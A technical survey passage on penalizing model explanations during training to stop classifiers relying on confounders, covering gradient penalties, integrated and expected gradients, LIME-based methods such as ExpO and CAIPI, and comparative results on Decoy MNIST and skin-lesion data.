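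Here $n$ runs over the training examples, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the features. $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model assigns to class $k$ for example $n$. The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Since $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, this term grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. The last term is weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small.

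The middle term is the explanation penalty. The annotation mask $A$ is 1 where someone has marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so this term penalizes only the gradients on marked features.

The penalty uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities because, Ross and colleagues report, this worked better than the gradient of the probability itself. The two-class case suggests a reason. Let $p = \sigma(z)$ be the probability of the first class, where $z$ is the model's raw score and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Then

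$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_d} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}$$

When the model is 99% sure, the first factor is about 0.01 and the second is −0.98. A network that relies on a confounder tends to be very sure about its training examples, so a penalty on the probability's gradient would be close to zero for them. (The summed version vanishes at $p = ½$.) But Ross and colleagues also tried the log-probability of the predicted class alone, which has a factor of $1-p$ and so also shrinks as the model becomes more certain. It worked about as well, only slightly less stably, so the difference between these factors may matter less than the algebra suggests.

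In logistic regression, $z$ is a weighted sum of the features and $\partial z / \partial x_d$ is the weight $w_d$. The penalty for each marked feature is $\lambda_1 (1-2p)^2 w_d^2$, which is weight decay applied only to those features. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input, so the penalty on the same pixel can differ between images.

### Why shrink the irrelevant gradients?

Ross and colleagues train the model to have near-zero gradients on features marked as irrelevant, rather than large gradients on features marked as relevant, for two reasons. First, even a relevant feature should have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, because a small change to it would not alter a confident prediction. Second, nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, whereas zero is an obvious target for an irrelevant feature.

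The penalty only discourages the model from relying on marked features. The cross-entropy term trains it to use unmarked features that still predict the label. If there are none, the model will either incur the penalty or predict badly.

The penalty disappears if the mask is all zeros and shrinks every gradient if it is all ones. Ross notes in his thesis that the all-ones case is close to double backpropagation, a method from 1992. Researchers still use unmasked penalties for purposes largely unrelated to explanations. *DREG* (2026) includes one as a baseline and reports that it consistently did worse than a penalty on the derivatives of the network's intermediate layers. The paper argues that a network's overall gradient can look well behaved while some of its layers amplify or distort the signal.

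*Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) uses a gradient penalty in training image generators that compete with a critic, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The critic's loss includes the penalty $\lambda(\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert_2 - 1)^2$, which pushes the length of the input gradient towards 1 rather than 0. The paper applies the penalty before the final sigmoid to preserve the gradient's scale, because the sigmoid would multiply the gradient by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the sigmoid's output, and this factor is never more than ¼.

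### Differentiating twice

Ordinary training runs one backward pass to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. The 2017 loss itself contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training needs one backward pass to compute this input gradient and a second to find how the penalty on it changes with each weight.

The software has to keep the intermediate results of the first pass until the second has finished. According to *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019), this more than doubles the memory needed for a given network and batch size, even for the simplest gradient penalty. The paper also says that every component of the network must be twice differentiable. ReLU isn't differentiable at zero, but Ross and colleagues trained ReLU networks this way without trouble. For example, the one-unit network $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, with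 $w$ and $x$ positive, has input gradient $vw$. A squared penalty is then $v^2w^2$, which changes smoothly with both weights. If $x$ is negative instead, the unit is off and the input gradient is zero, so the penalty has no effect on the weights.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Researchers normally choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on validation data held back from training. This method fails if the validation data contain the same confounder as the training data, because the best value of $\lambda_1$ may then appear to be zero.

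Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty are about equally large, which in most of their experiments meant $\lambda_1 = 1000$. An error of a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy, but a much larger value made the cross-entropy negligible, and the model did no better than guessing. The rule's main attraction is that it requires no clean data. However, Ross and colleagues needed clean data to check it, because they could see where accuracy peaked only by testing without the confounder. Someone with a real confounded dataset would have to use the rule without being able to check it this way.

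### The 2017 experiments

On Decoy MNIST, masking the grey patch in every training image raised test accuracy from 55% to 96%, the same accuracy the network reaches on plain MNIST. The patch is uninformative in the test images, so the network must have largely stopped relying on it.

On Iris-Cancer, removing the four Iris features from the test set lowered the accuracy of the network trained without masking from 92% to 81%. Networks trained with those features masked had nearly identical accuracy whether or not the test set included them.

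The Toy Colors experiment tested how many annotations the method needs, using 5×5 images that a network can classify by either of two rules. Under ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. With the corners masked, it learned the rule about the top-middle pixels instead. Across a wide range of settings in between, it used a mixture of both.

The switch required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated images. The dataset must have had roughly 20,000 images, so if the 50 annotated images had been scattered at random, about half the batches of 256 would have contained none. The network would have spent those steps learning the corner rule without any penalty.

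Masks can also reduce the need for training data. The network reached 95% accuracy on fewer than 100 training images when every pixel except the corners was masked, but needed almost 10,000 without a mask. That mask reveals much of the answer, since it leaves only 4 of 25 pixels unpenalized. Masking the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suspect that the other rule is harder to learn. With four colours, the corners can match in 4 ways, but three pixels can all differ in 24.

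These conditions were favourable because the networks were small and Ross and colleagues had built all three datasets themselves. They therefore knew exactly which features to mask and that other features could predict the label.

### Training without annotations

Often nobody knows what to mask. For this case Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation, which trains a series of models and gets each mask from the models before it:

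1. Train a model with no mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on the training set, and mark every entry that is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one.
3. Train a new model with the marked entries as its mask.
4. Add the new model's large entries to the mask, and repeat.

They often used $c = 0.67$, which marked 2% to 5% of the entries. The process stops when accuracy drops or the gradients no longer change. An expert then looks through the models and chooses one.

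On Toy Colors, the first model used the corners and the second used the top-middle pixels. The third had noisy gradients and did no better than guessing, as expected, because there are only two rules to find. Ross and colleagues warn against reading too much into the third model's accuracy, because they had to raise $\lambda_1$ to a million to get it. On Decoy MNIST, the second model recovered the baseline accuracy without anyone having marked the patch, though some models were using the patch again by the last round. On Iris-Cancer, later models had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy than the first. On the newsgroup posts, training accuracy mostly stayed high while test accuracy was unstable.

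The procedure worked on Decoy MNIST because the first model happened to rely on the confounding patch. If the first model had relied on the digit, the same steps would have penalised the digit and pushed the second model towards the patch. So the method produces alternative models, and the expert still has to recognise the right one.

It can also fail to offer any. Ross's thesis gives an example with two features, where one class lies in the upper right quadrant and the other in the lower left. Either feature alone would separate them, but the first network draws a diagonal boundary that uses both. The mask then covers everything, and the next model gets a penalty on all its gradients, with no reason to prefer one feature to the other. Ross's remedy is to train the models together and penalise the squared cosine similarity of their input gradients $v$ and $w$:

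$$\mathrm{sim}(v, w) = \frac{(v^\top w)^2}{(v^\top v)(w^\top w) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. The score is lowest when the gradients are at right angles, and in the example one network learned a horizontal boundary and the other a vertical one. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) extends this idea to other two-dimensional datasets with gaps between the points. Training the same network from different random starting points gave nearly identical boundaries, but adding even a weak penalty made them clearly different.

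In two dimensions, only one direction is orthogonal to a given gradient. For images there are enormously many, and Mucsányi and colleagues warn that most of them may be useless. Two models can have orthogonal gradients and still behave identically on every realistic input. For example, if $x_1 = x_2$ in all real data, the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ agree on every example even though their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal.

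*Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) raises the converse problem. It proves that when data is generated from two hidden factors that are independent once the label is known, the best classifiers for each factor generally have input gradients that aren't orthogonal. The penalty can therefore push a model away from the alternative it should find.

### Integrated gradients as a target

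A penalty on integrated gradients can reach a feature like $x_1$ in the worked example, where the input gradient is zero. Give that example adjustable weights,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a\min(1, x_1) + b\,x_2$$

and keep the point (2, 1) and the reference (0, 0). The input gradient for $x_1$ is zero whatever $a$ is, but the integrated gradients score is exactly $a$. A squared penalty on that score is $a^2$, which training can lower by making $a$ smaller.

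The score is also in units of the model's output, so a person can sensibly ask for a value other than zero. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, made use of this with a loss that compares each attribution $a_i$ with a target $t_i$:

$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$$

The sum covers only the words on a chosen list. Each word enters the network as a vector of 128 numbers, and adding up the scores of those numbers gives the word's attribution.

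Liu and Avci worked on a classifier for toxic comments, trained on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Identity terms such as "gay" occur in many abusive comments, and the classifier had learned to treat them as abuse. It gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. Liu and Avci set a target attribution of zero for a list of identity terms. After training with this target, the two sentences scored 14.1% and 14.4%, and the average attribution of "gay" fell from 0.272 to 0.000.

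The Wikipedia test set has the same bias as the training set, so they also tested on sentences built from templates, such as "I am ___" and "I hate ___", with different identity terms in the blank. The table compares their method with two simpler remedies. F1 combines the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches with the share of flagged comments that are toxic. AUC is the chance that a toxic sentence gets a higher score than a harmless one. Each gap is the sum, over all identity terms, of the difference between the term's error rate and the overall rate, ignoring sign, so zero is best.

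| Training method | F1, Wikipedia | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Identity terms all replaced by one token | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution target of zero | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, then two epochs with the target | 0.720 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

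Replacing the terms removes the gaps by construction, but it discards information the classifier needs, and F1 drops sharply. The attribution target nearly removes the gaps without visibly lowering F1. Its gain in F1 over ordinary training is less certain, because Liu and Avci averaged five runs and report a maximum variance of 0.012, which is a standard deviation of about 0.11 if they mean variance literally.

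Liu and Avci also tried the opposite, a target attribution of 1 for a list of toxic words, to help the classifier learn from little data. With 1% or 5% of the training set, this beat ordinary training by a wide margin, but the advantage shrank with more data. A simple rule that flags any comment containing a listed word did better than both until the training set grew. The target of 1 is also odd because attributions add up to the change in the output probability, so they can't total more than 1. Two toxic words in the same comment can't both reach the target unless other words have negative attributions. With a tenth of the data, the average attributions of the five toxic words they report were between 0.29 and 0.68.

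Penalizing integrated gradients makes training slower. Liu and Avci approximated the integral with 50 points, so each step needed 50 input gradients and a second differentiation through them. Training took 30 minutes instead of one. Using 10 points cut this to 6 minutes, but 10 is fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for approximating the integral accurately. Liu and Avci also stopped the penalty from adjusting the word vectors directly, partly because the second derivatives for these were slow to compute.

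They acknowledge that the classifier learns to ignore an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult, and that a person has to write the list of terms.

Integrated gradients also require a choice of reference, which determines which features the penalty can affect. For example, if the reference were black and the confounder were a black border, no penalty on integrated gradients could discourage the model from using the border, because pixels that match the reference always score zero.

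### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, tackled both the cost and the choice of reference. Their method, expected gradients, uses the whole training set as references and averages the integrated gradients over them. They write this as a single average over a random reference $x'$ from the data and a random position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on the path:

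$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output over the data. Because the formula is an average, a random sample can estimate it. On synthetic data the estimates stabilized after 100 to 200 samples, but Erion and colleagues found that one sample per example was enough for training in their image experiments. This adds one input gradient computation per step. The references can come from the same batch, so training requires no extra data loading.

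They attribute this to averaging over many training steps, but that is only part of the explanation. If $g$ is a one-sample estimate of a score $\phi$, then the average of $g^2$ is $\phi^2$ plus the variance of $g$, so a squared penalty on single samples also penalises the variance. Suppose the derivative is +1 along half the path and −1 along the other half, and the distance is 1. The exact score and its penalty are both zero, but every single sample gives a penalty of 1. With a target of zero, the one-sample penalty is therefore stricter, because it falls to zero only if the gradient vanishes at nearly every point sampled during training.

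Erion and colleagues also moved away from targets for individual features, because people often don't know which features should matter. They call any penalty on attributions an attribution prior, and theirs concern how the scores relate to one another. One asks for a few large scores and many small ones. Another asks neighbouring pixels to have similar scores, by adding up the absolute differences between them:

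$$\Omega = \sum_{i,j} |\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1} - \phi_{i,j}|$$

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos, the network trained with this penalty on expected gradients was more than twice as accurate as one trained without it when the researchers added heavy noise to the test images. The same penalty on input gradients did not achieve this. However, the expected gradients penalty reduced accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. With a weaker penalty, clean accuracy was 92.5% and the gain under noise was modest, but penalising input gradients also gave a modest gain. Expected gradients therefore had a clear advantage here only at a penalty strength that few people would want to use.

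Their experiment with gene data is more convincing. The task was to predict, from each patient's gene activity, how leukaemia cells from 218 patients respond to 145 drugs. Erion and colleagues took a published map of which genes interact and penalised differences in importance between connected genes, $\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2$, where $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection and $\bar\phi_i$ is the average size of gene $i$'s importance score. Over ten training runs, the penalty significantly improved predictions for new patients ($p = 0.002$). When the connections were shuffled at random, the penalty gave no significant improvement ($p = 0.23$), which suggests that the biological information in the map mattered. Applying the same penalty to input gradients also gave no significant improvement.

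### Penalties on other scores

In principle, any differentiable score can replace the gradient. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) keeps the 2017 loss but penalises gradients at the last convolutional layer, the ones that Grad-CAM uses. That layer's grid is coarser than the image, so the penalty can't follow the finer details of a mask.

Rieger and colleagues penalise scores from contextual decomposition, which splits the model's output into $\beta$, the part due to a chosen group of features, and $\gamma$, everything else. The method computes this split layer by layer during the forward pass, so training needs no second differentiation. Because the scores cover groups, the penalty can also target interactions between features. In one experiment with coloured digits, they set the importance of every isolated pixel to zero, so the network could use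 shapes but not colour.

Influence functions measure the effect of training examples instead of features. As *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) explains, they estimate how the model's parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more. They require second derivatives, which are slow to compute, and training on them would require differentiating once more. The estimates may not justify the extra computation. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) starts from findings that influence functions poorly predict the effect of removing an example and retraining, and shows that an example's influence fades as training goes on.

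| Score | What a penalty on it controls | Main cost in training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | effect of a tiny change in a feature | one input gradient, differentiated again | Ross and colleagues |
| Integrated gradients | a feature's contribution since one reference | 10 to 50 input gradients, differentiated again | Liu and Avci |
| Expected gradients | a feature's contribution relative to the data | one or more input gradients, differentiated again | Erion and colleagues |
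| Grad-CAM | effect of a region in the last convolutional layer | one gradient at that layer, differentiated again | *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* |
| Contextual decomposition | contribution of a chosen group of features | an extra forward calculation per group | Rieger and colleagues |
| Influence functions | effect of a training example on the parameters | second derivatives in the score itself | *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (the score only) |

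Rieger and colleagues left expected gradients out of their largest experiment because, they wrote, it was too slow and needed too much memory. Erion and colleagues reran that experiment's code and found that, under the same training conditions, both expected gradients and the 2017 loss were faster than contextual decomposition and used less memory. They traced the earlier result to a shortcut in which Rieger and colleagues froze the network's early layers and computed those layers' share of the decomposition in advance. The shortcut is legitimate when only the last layers need training. But contextual decomposition needs a separate forward pass for every group, so it suits a mask with one patch per image much better than a penalty on thousands of individual scores.

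The experiment used photos of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did. On test photos without patches, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.87, and removing the patched photos from training gave 0.88, both without an explanation penalty. Penalising contextual decomposition explanations gave 0.89, and the 2017 loss gave only 0.75. Rieger and colleagues concluded that penalising gradients hinders learning of the relevant features. But they had to run the 2017 loss with small batches and a very low learning rate, and memory limits kept them from searching for better settings, so poor tuning could explain the result equally well.

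## Can LIME be used as a training signal?

An ordinary LIME explanation cannot be used in a loss the way an input gradient can. Researchers have either modified LIME to make this possible, or kept it outside the loss and used its output to create or weight training examples.

### What stands in the way

Random sampling is the smallest problem with using LIME as a training signal. Expected gradients are also random, and training still works because the errors average out over many steps. But expected gradients can be estimated from a single sample, while LIME has to fit a weight for every piece of the input at once. With 60 superpixels and a constant term, that takes at least 61 altered images, and many more for a stable estimate.

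The linear fit isn't a serious obstacle either. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes LIME without regularization as a linear operator on the model's outputs. Put the random masks in a matrix $Z$, the proximity weights in a diagonal matrix $\Pi$ and the model's outputs in a vector $y$. The least-squares solution is then

$$w = (Z^\top \Pi Z)^{-1} Z^\top \Pi\, y = A\,y$$

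The matrix $A$ depends on the masks and not on the model, so each LIME weight is a fixed combination of the model's outputs, $w_j = \sum_i A_{ji} f(z_i)$. The LIME weights are therefore as easy to differentiate during training as the outputs, and they don't need the second differentiation that a gradient penalty requires.

Feature selection prevents LIME from working as a training signal. Suppose a genuine feature adds 1 to the output, a confounder adds $a$, and LIME can list only one feature. If $a$ is 1.01, LIME lists the confounder, and a squared penalty on its weight is about 1.02. If $a$ is 0.99, LIME lists the genuine feature and the penalty is zero. Training would therefore reduce $a$ only to just below 1, and the model would still use the confounder almost as much as the genuine feature.

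LIME is also much slower than gradients. At the speeds Ross and colleagues measured on a laptop, computing attributions for one pass through the Decoy MNIST training images takes about 26 hours with LIME and under three seconds with gradients. A penalty needs fresh attributions on every pass because the network keeps changing, so computing them for a 50-pass training run would take about 53 days with LIME and a little over two minutes with gradients.

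Better hardware would shorten both times, but *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) found a gap of similar size on a different task. LIME took 6 hours to rank a network's features for 25,000 examples, and the paper's own method took half a second.

### Penalising a bad linear fit

The closest thing to LIME inside a loss is ExpO, short for explanation-based optimization, from Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. For each training example $x$, it goes through these steps:

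1. Draw $m$ random points $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$ around $x$.
2. Run the model on all of them.
3. Fit a linear model with weights $\beta_x$ to the outputs by least squares, without selecting features.
4. Add the average squared error of that fit to the loss:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j) - \beta_x^\top x'_j\big)^2$$

Every step is differentiable, so ordinary training can reduce $R$. The model becomes closer to linear around each example, so later LIME explanations describe it more accurately.

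On seven regression datasets, this penalty often cut the error of LIME's explanations by more than half, and the models predicted about as well as before or slightly better. Plumb and colleagues also asked 60 people to raise a predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, guided by explanations. They excluded six people who seemed to be clicking at random. The rest needed 8.0 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with an ordinary one.

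ExpO does not control which features the model uses, because it penalizes the error of the fit and not the weights $\beta_x$. A model that relied only on a confounder would incur no penalty if it used the confounder linearly. Plumb and colleagues state that ExpO is meant to improve the quality of explanations, while the 2017 gradient penalty is meant to change their content.

ExpO also changes the content of LIME's explanations as a side effect. For one house in the data, LIME gave non-zero weights (after rounding) to all 11 features under ordinary training and to 7 under ExpO. The four that fell to zero had weights of only 0.1 or −0.1 under ordinary training, while the weight of LSTAT went from −0.3 to −0.5. But LIME fit the ordinarily trained model poorly at this house, with an error of 1.15 compared with 0.02 for the ExpO model, so some of the original weights may have been wrong.

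One could also penalise the entries of $\beta_x$ that belong to marked features. That would be a true LIME penalty, but it would add little new signal. When the random points are Gaussian noise around $x$, the fitted weights estimate the average input gradient over those points, so the penalty would be a smoothed version of the gradient penalty that takes much more computation. With no more samples than features, a linear model can fit every point exactly and $R$ is zero. A 784-pixel MNIST image would therefore need more than 784 model runs. Plumb and colleagues also tried a variant that needs less computation because it perturbs one randomly chosen feature at a time. It improved the explanations too, though by less on average.

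### LIME scores as loss weights

Mazumder, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing the Power of Explanations for Incremental Training*, use LIME to weight training examples. Their network recognises spoken commands such as "yes" and "go" from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. After an initial round of training, they collect the validation recordings that the network misclassifies. They run LIME twice on each one, once for the predicted class and once for the true class. The recording's weight in the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of segment scores. They then add these recordings to the training set and continue training.

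Suppose a recording of "go" has three segments, and the network classifies it as "no". If LIME's scores are (0.6, 0.1, 0) for "no" and (0.1, 0.5, 0) for "go", the weight is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The recordings already in the training set have a weight of 1. So unless the weights are rescaled, this mistake counts for less than half as much as an ordinary example, even though the weighting was meant to emphasize the network's mistakes.

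The method raised accuracy from 90.2% to 90.9% over six runs. In a longer experiment with 16 rounds of added data, Mazumder and colleagues report results for five rounds. In those, the weights alone raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, with standard errors about as large. Gains were bigger when they added a second technique that protects what the network has already learned, but they did not report results for that technique without the LIME weights.

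The paper mentions the obvious alternative, a fixed high weight for every misclassified example, but sets it aside without reporting a test. So it's unclear whether LIME contributed anything. Even if it did, a single number per recording doesn't show which segments the network should use, and the method could not steer a model away from a confounder.

### CAIPI and counterexamples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, put a person between LIME and the model. They named their method CAIPI, after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes. It extends active learning, in which a model picks out the unlabelled examples that would be most useful to have labelled and a person labels them. CAIPI works as follows:

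1. Train a model on the examples labelled so far.
2. Pick an informative unlabelled example, typically one the model is unsure about.
3. Show a person the example, the model's prediction and a LIME explanation with at most $k$ non-zero weights.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the listed components that should not matter.
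5. For each marked component, make $c$ copies of the example with the same label and with that component altered. These copies are called counterexamples.
6. Add everything to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The alteration can be random noise, some other fixed value, or the same component taken from another training example of the same class. In Decoy MNIST, however, every training image of a 7 has a patch of the same shade, so swapping the patches of two 7s would teach the network nothing. Random shades break the link between patch and label.

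The crowd workers who helped Ribeiro and colleagues deleted suspicious words from the data. CAIPI leaves the component in and makes it uninformative, which also works for things that have no column in the data, such as snow in an image. LIME's slowness hardly matters with CAIPI, because only the examples that a person looks at need an explanation. At the speed Ross and colleagues reported, 100 explanations would take about two and a half minutes. The model can be of any kind, including a random forest, because training doesn't differentiate through the explanation.

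Counterexamples have a close connection to attributions even so. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, start from occlusion, which scores a feature by how much the output changes when a background value $b_i$ replaces it:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } b_i)$$

If an expert thinks the score should be $R_i^*$ and the right output for $x$ is $y$, then the altered input should have the output $y - R_i^*$. Michiels and colleagues add the altered input, with this output, to the training data. When $R_i^*$ is zero, the altered input keeps the label $y$ and is a CAIPI counterexample.

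So a counterexample trains the model towards an occlusion score of zero. It does something similar to LIME's score, because LIME's weights tend to occlusion scores as the proximity weighting gets narrower, according to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. (This holds for the exact fit over all possible masks. With a limited number of samples, very few masks remove just one piece, and the fit can break down.)

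Zero is the right target score for a confounder, but the wrong one for a feature that a person crosses out by mistake. If a feature in a linear process has a true coefficient of 2, a value of 3 and a background value of 0, its correct score is 6. Given that score, Michiels and colleagues' extra example has the target $y - 6$, and the original and extra examples together fix the coefficient at 2. A CAIPI counterexample has the target $y$ and pushes the coefficient to 0.

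Counterexamples have one clear advantage over a gradient penalty, which a network can satisfy by becoming flat around each training image while still depending on the patch further away. Becoming flat isn't enough to satisfy a counterexample, because the network has to give the right answer after the patch has really changed. However, someone has to decide what a sensible change looks like. Random shades are easy to generate for a grey square, but it's less obvious what should replace the snow behind a wolf. Ross and colleagues gave this difficulty as a reason to prefer their own method, which needs no rules for altering inputs.

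### What the cut-off hides

A person using CAIPI can correct only the components that LIME lists. Suppose a classifier gives a newsgroup post a high probability of being about Christianity. Six words about religion add 0.06 each, for a total of 0.36, and fifteen words from the post's header add 0.04 each, for a total of 0.60. A LIME explanation limited to six words will list only the religious ones. The person sees a right answer with sensible reasons, so they don't correct the model's reliance on the header.

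The header words might appear in explanations of other posts, such as a short one that says little about religion. CAIPI would still work poorly, because it alters one marked component at a time. If the person marks a single header word, the counterexample still contains the other fourteen, which are enough to predict the label.

Results on Iris-Cancer, a dataset that combines flower and tumour measurements, suggest that LIME's omissions are a problem in practice. LIME missed the flower features that the network depended on, so someone correcting its explanations could not have marked those features as wrong.

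A gradient penalty acts on every marked feature, whatever its rank, but somebody has to mark the features first. A person who doesn't yet know about the confounder probably won't find it in a list of 5,000 gradient entries. A short LIME list is much better for noticing such a problem, after which a complete mask is the better basis for correcting it.

### Six methods on three datasets

The first test of counterexamples on images used clothing photos from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, with grey patches added as in Decoy MNIST. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* reports a test accuracy of 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per training image and 85% with three or five. The 2017 gradient penalty also reached 85%. The researchers simulated a user who made no mistakes and randomised the patch in every training image, so the experiment tested the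 counterexamples but not whether LIME would have revealed the patch.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, ran a broader comparison of six methods:

- the gradient penalty of 2017
- the same penalty on Grad-CAM maps
- the same penalty on influence functions
- the penalty on contextual decomposition scores
- HINT, which rewards a network when its Grad-CAM map matches a mask of the relevant region
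- counterexamples with a randomised patch

They used a small convolutional network for Decoy MNIST and its fashion version. For ISIC19, a collection of about 21,000 photos of benign and malignant skin lesions, they used VGG16, a larger network already trained on everyday photos. Some of the benign lesions have a coloured patch next to them. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

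| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | ISIC19, malignant photos and benign ones without patches | ISIC19, malignant photos and benign ones with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on data without grey patches | 98.8 | 89.1 | – | – |
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | 93.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| Influence function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 94.5 |
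| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 92.3 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 92.8 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 92.6 |

On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty and the counterexamples both restored accuracy to about 99%, the level of a network trained without patches. They also did well on the fashion version, where HINT brought no improvement and two of the penalties recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On ISIC19, no method improved accuracy on the photos without patches.

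Friedrich and colleagues list LIME as the explanation method paired with counterexamples, but they note that no method used LIME internally, and the corrections came from ready-made masks of the patches. As in the earlier experiment, the counterexamples would have been the same without LIME.

Counterexamples were the fastest correction. Training on Decoy MNIST took 178 seconds with them, compared with 96 for ordinary training, 492 for the gradient penalty and 1,009 for influence functions. They also have no penalty strength to tune. Friedrich and colleagues chose the strengths of the other methods by test accuracy on images with random patches, an option that someone with a real confounder would not have.

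But counterexamples needed far more annotated images than the gradient penalty, which could overcome the patch with a few dozen. They also helped much less when the masks covered only half of each patch. Their gain on Decoy MNIST fell from 20.0 percentage points to 6.7, because the model could still predict the label from the other half. The gain from the gradient penalty barely changed (19.9 and 19.6 points). CAIPI would have the same problem with incomplete masks if a LIME explanation listed only one superpixel of a larger confounder.

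Friedrich and colleagues also tried masks over regions that contained neither the patch nor the digit. These should have made no difference, and with counterexamples the difference was only 0.3 points. The contextual decomposition penalty, however, gained 17.8 points from these masks and 18.2 from the correct ones, so its success on Decoy MNIST is little evidence of the annotations' value.

### Does the network still use the patch?

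Friedrich and colleagues then explained each trained network with three methods and measured how much of the patch each explanation marked as important. The table gives this "wrong reason" score as a percentage, and lower is better.

| Training | MNIST: gradient | MNIST: Grad-CAM | MNIST: LIME | Fashion: gradient | Fashion: Grad-CAM | Fashion: LIME | ISIC19: gradient | ISIC19: Grad-CAM | ISIC19: LIME |
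|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| Influence function penalty | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
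| HINT | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

After training with the gradient penalty, the score on Decoy MNIST is 0% for gradients but 32.1% for LIME. This score is the percentage of the patch's pixels that count as active, not the share of the attribution that falls on the patch. Friedrich and colleagues set negative attributions to zero, scale the rest to lie between 0 and 1, and count a pixel as active if its value exceeds a threshold, such as the average over all the maps in the test set. If the threshold is 0.10, a patch whose pixels all have a value of 0.11 scores 100%, the same as a patch whose pixels all have a value of 1.

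LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. If the patch lies inside one superpixel, either all of the patch's pixels are active or none are. An average of 32.1% would then mean that the superpixel containing the patch was above the threshold in about a third of the test images.

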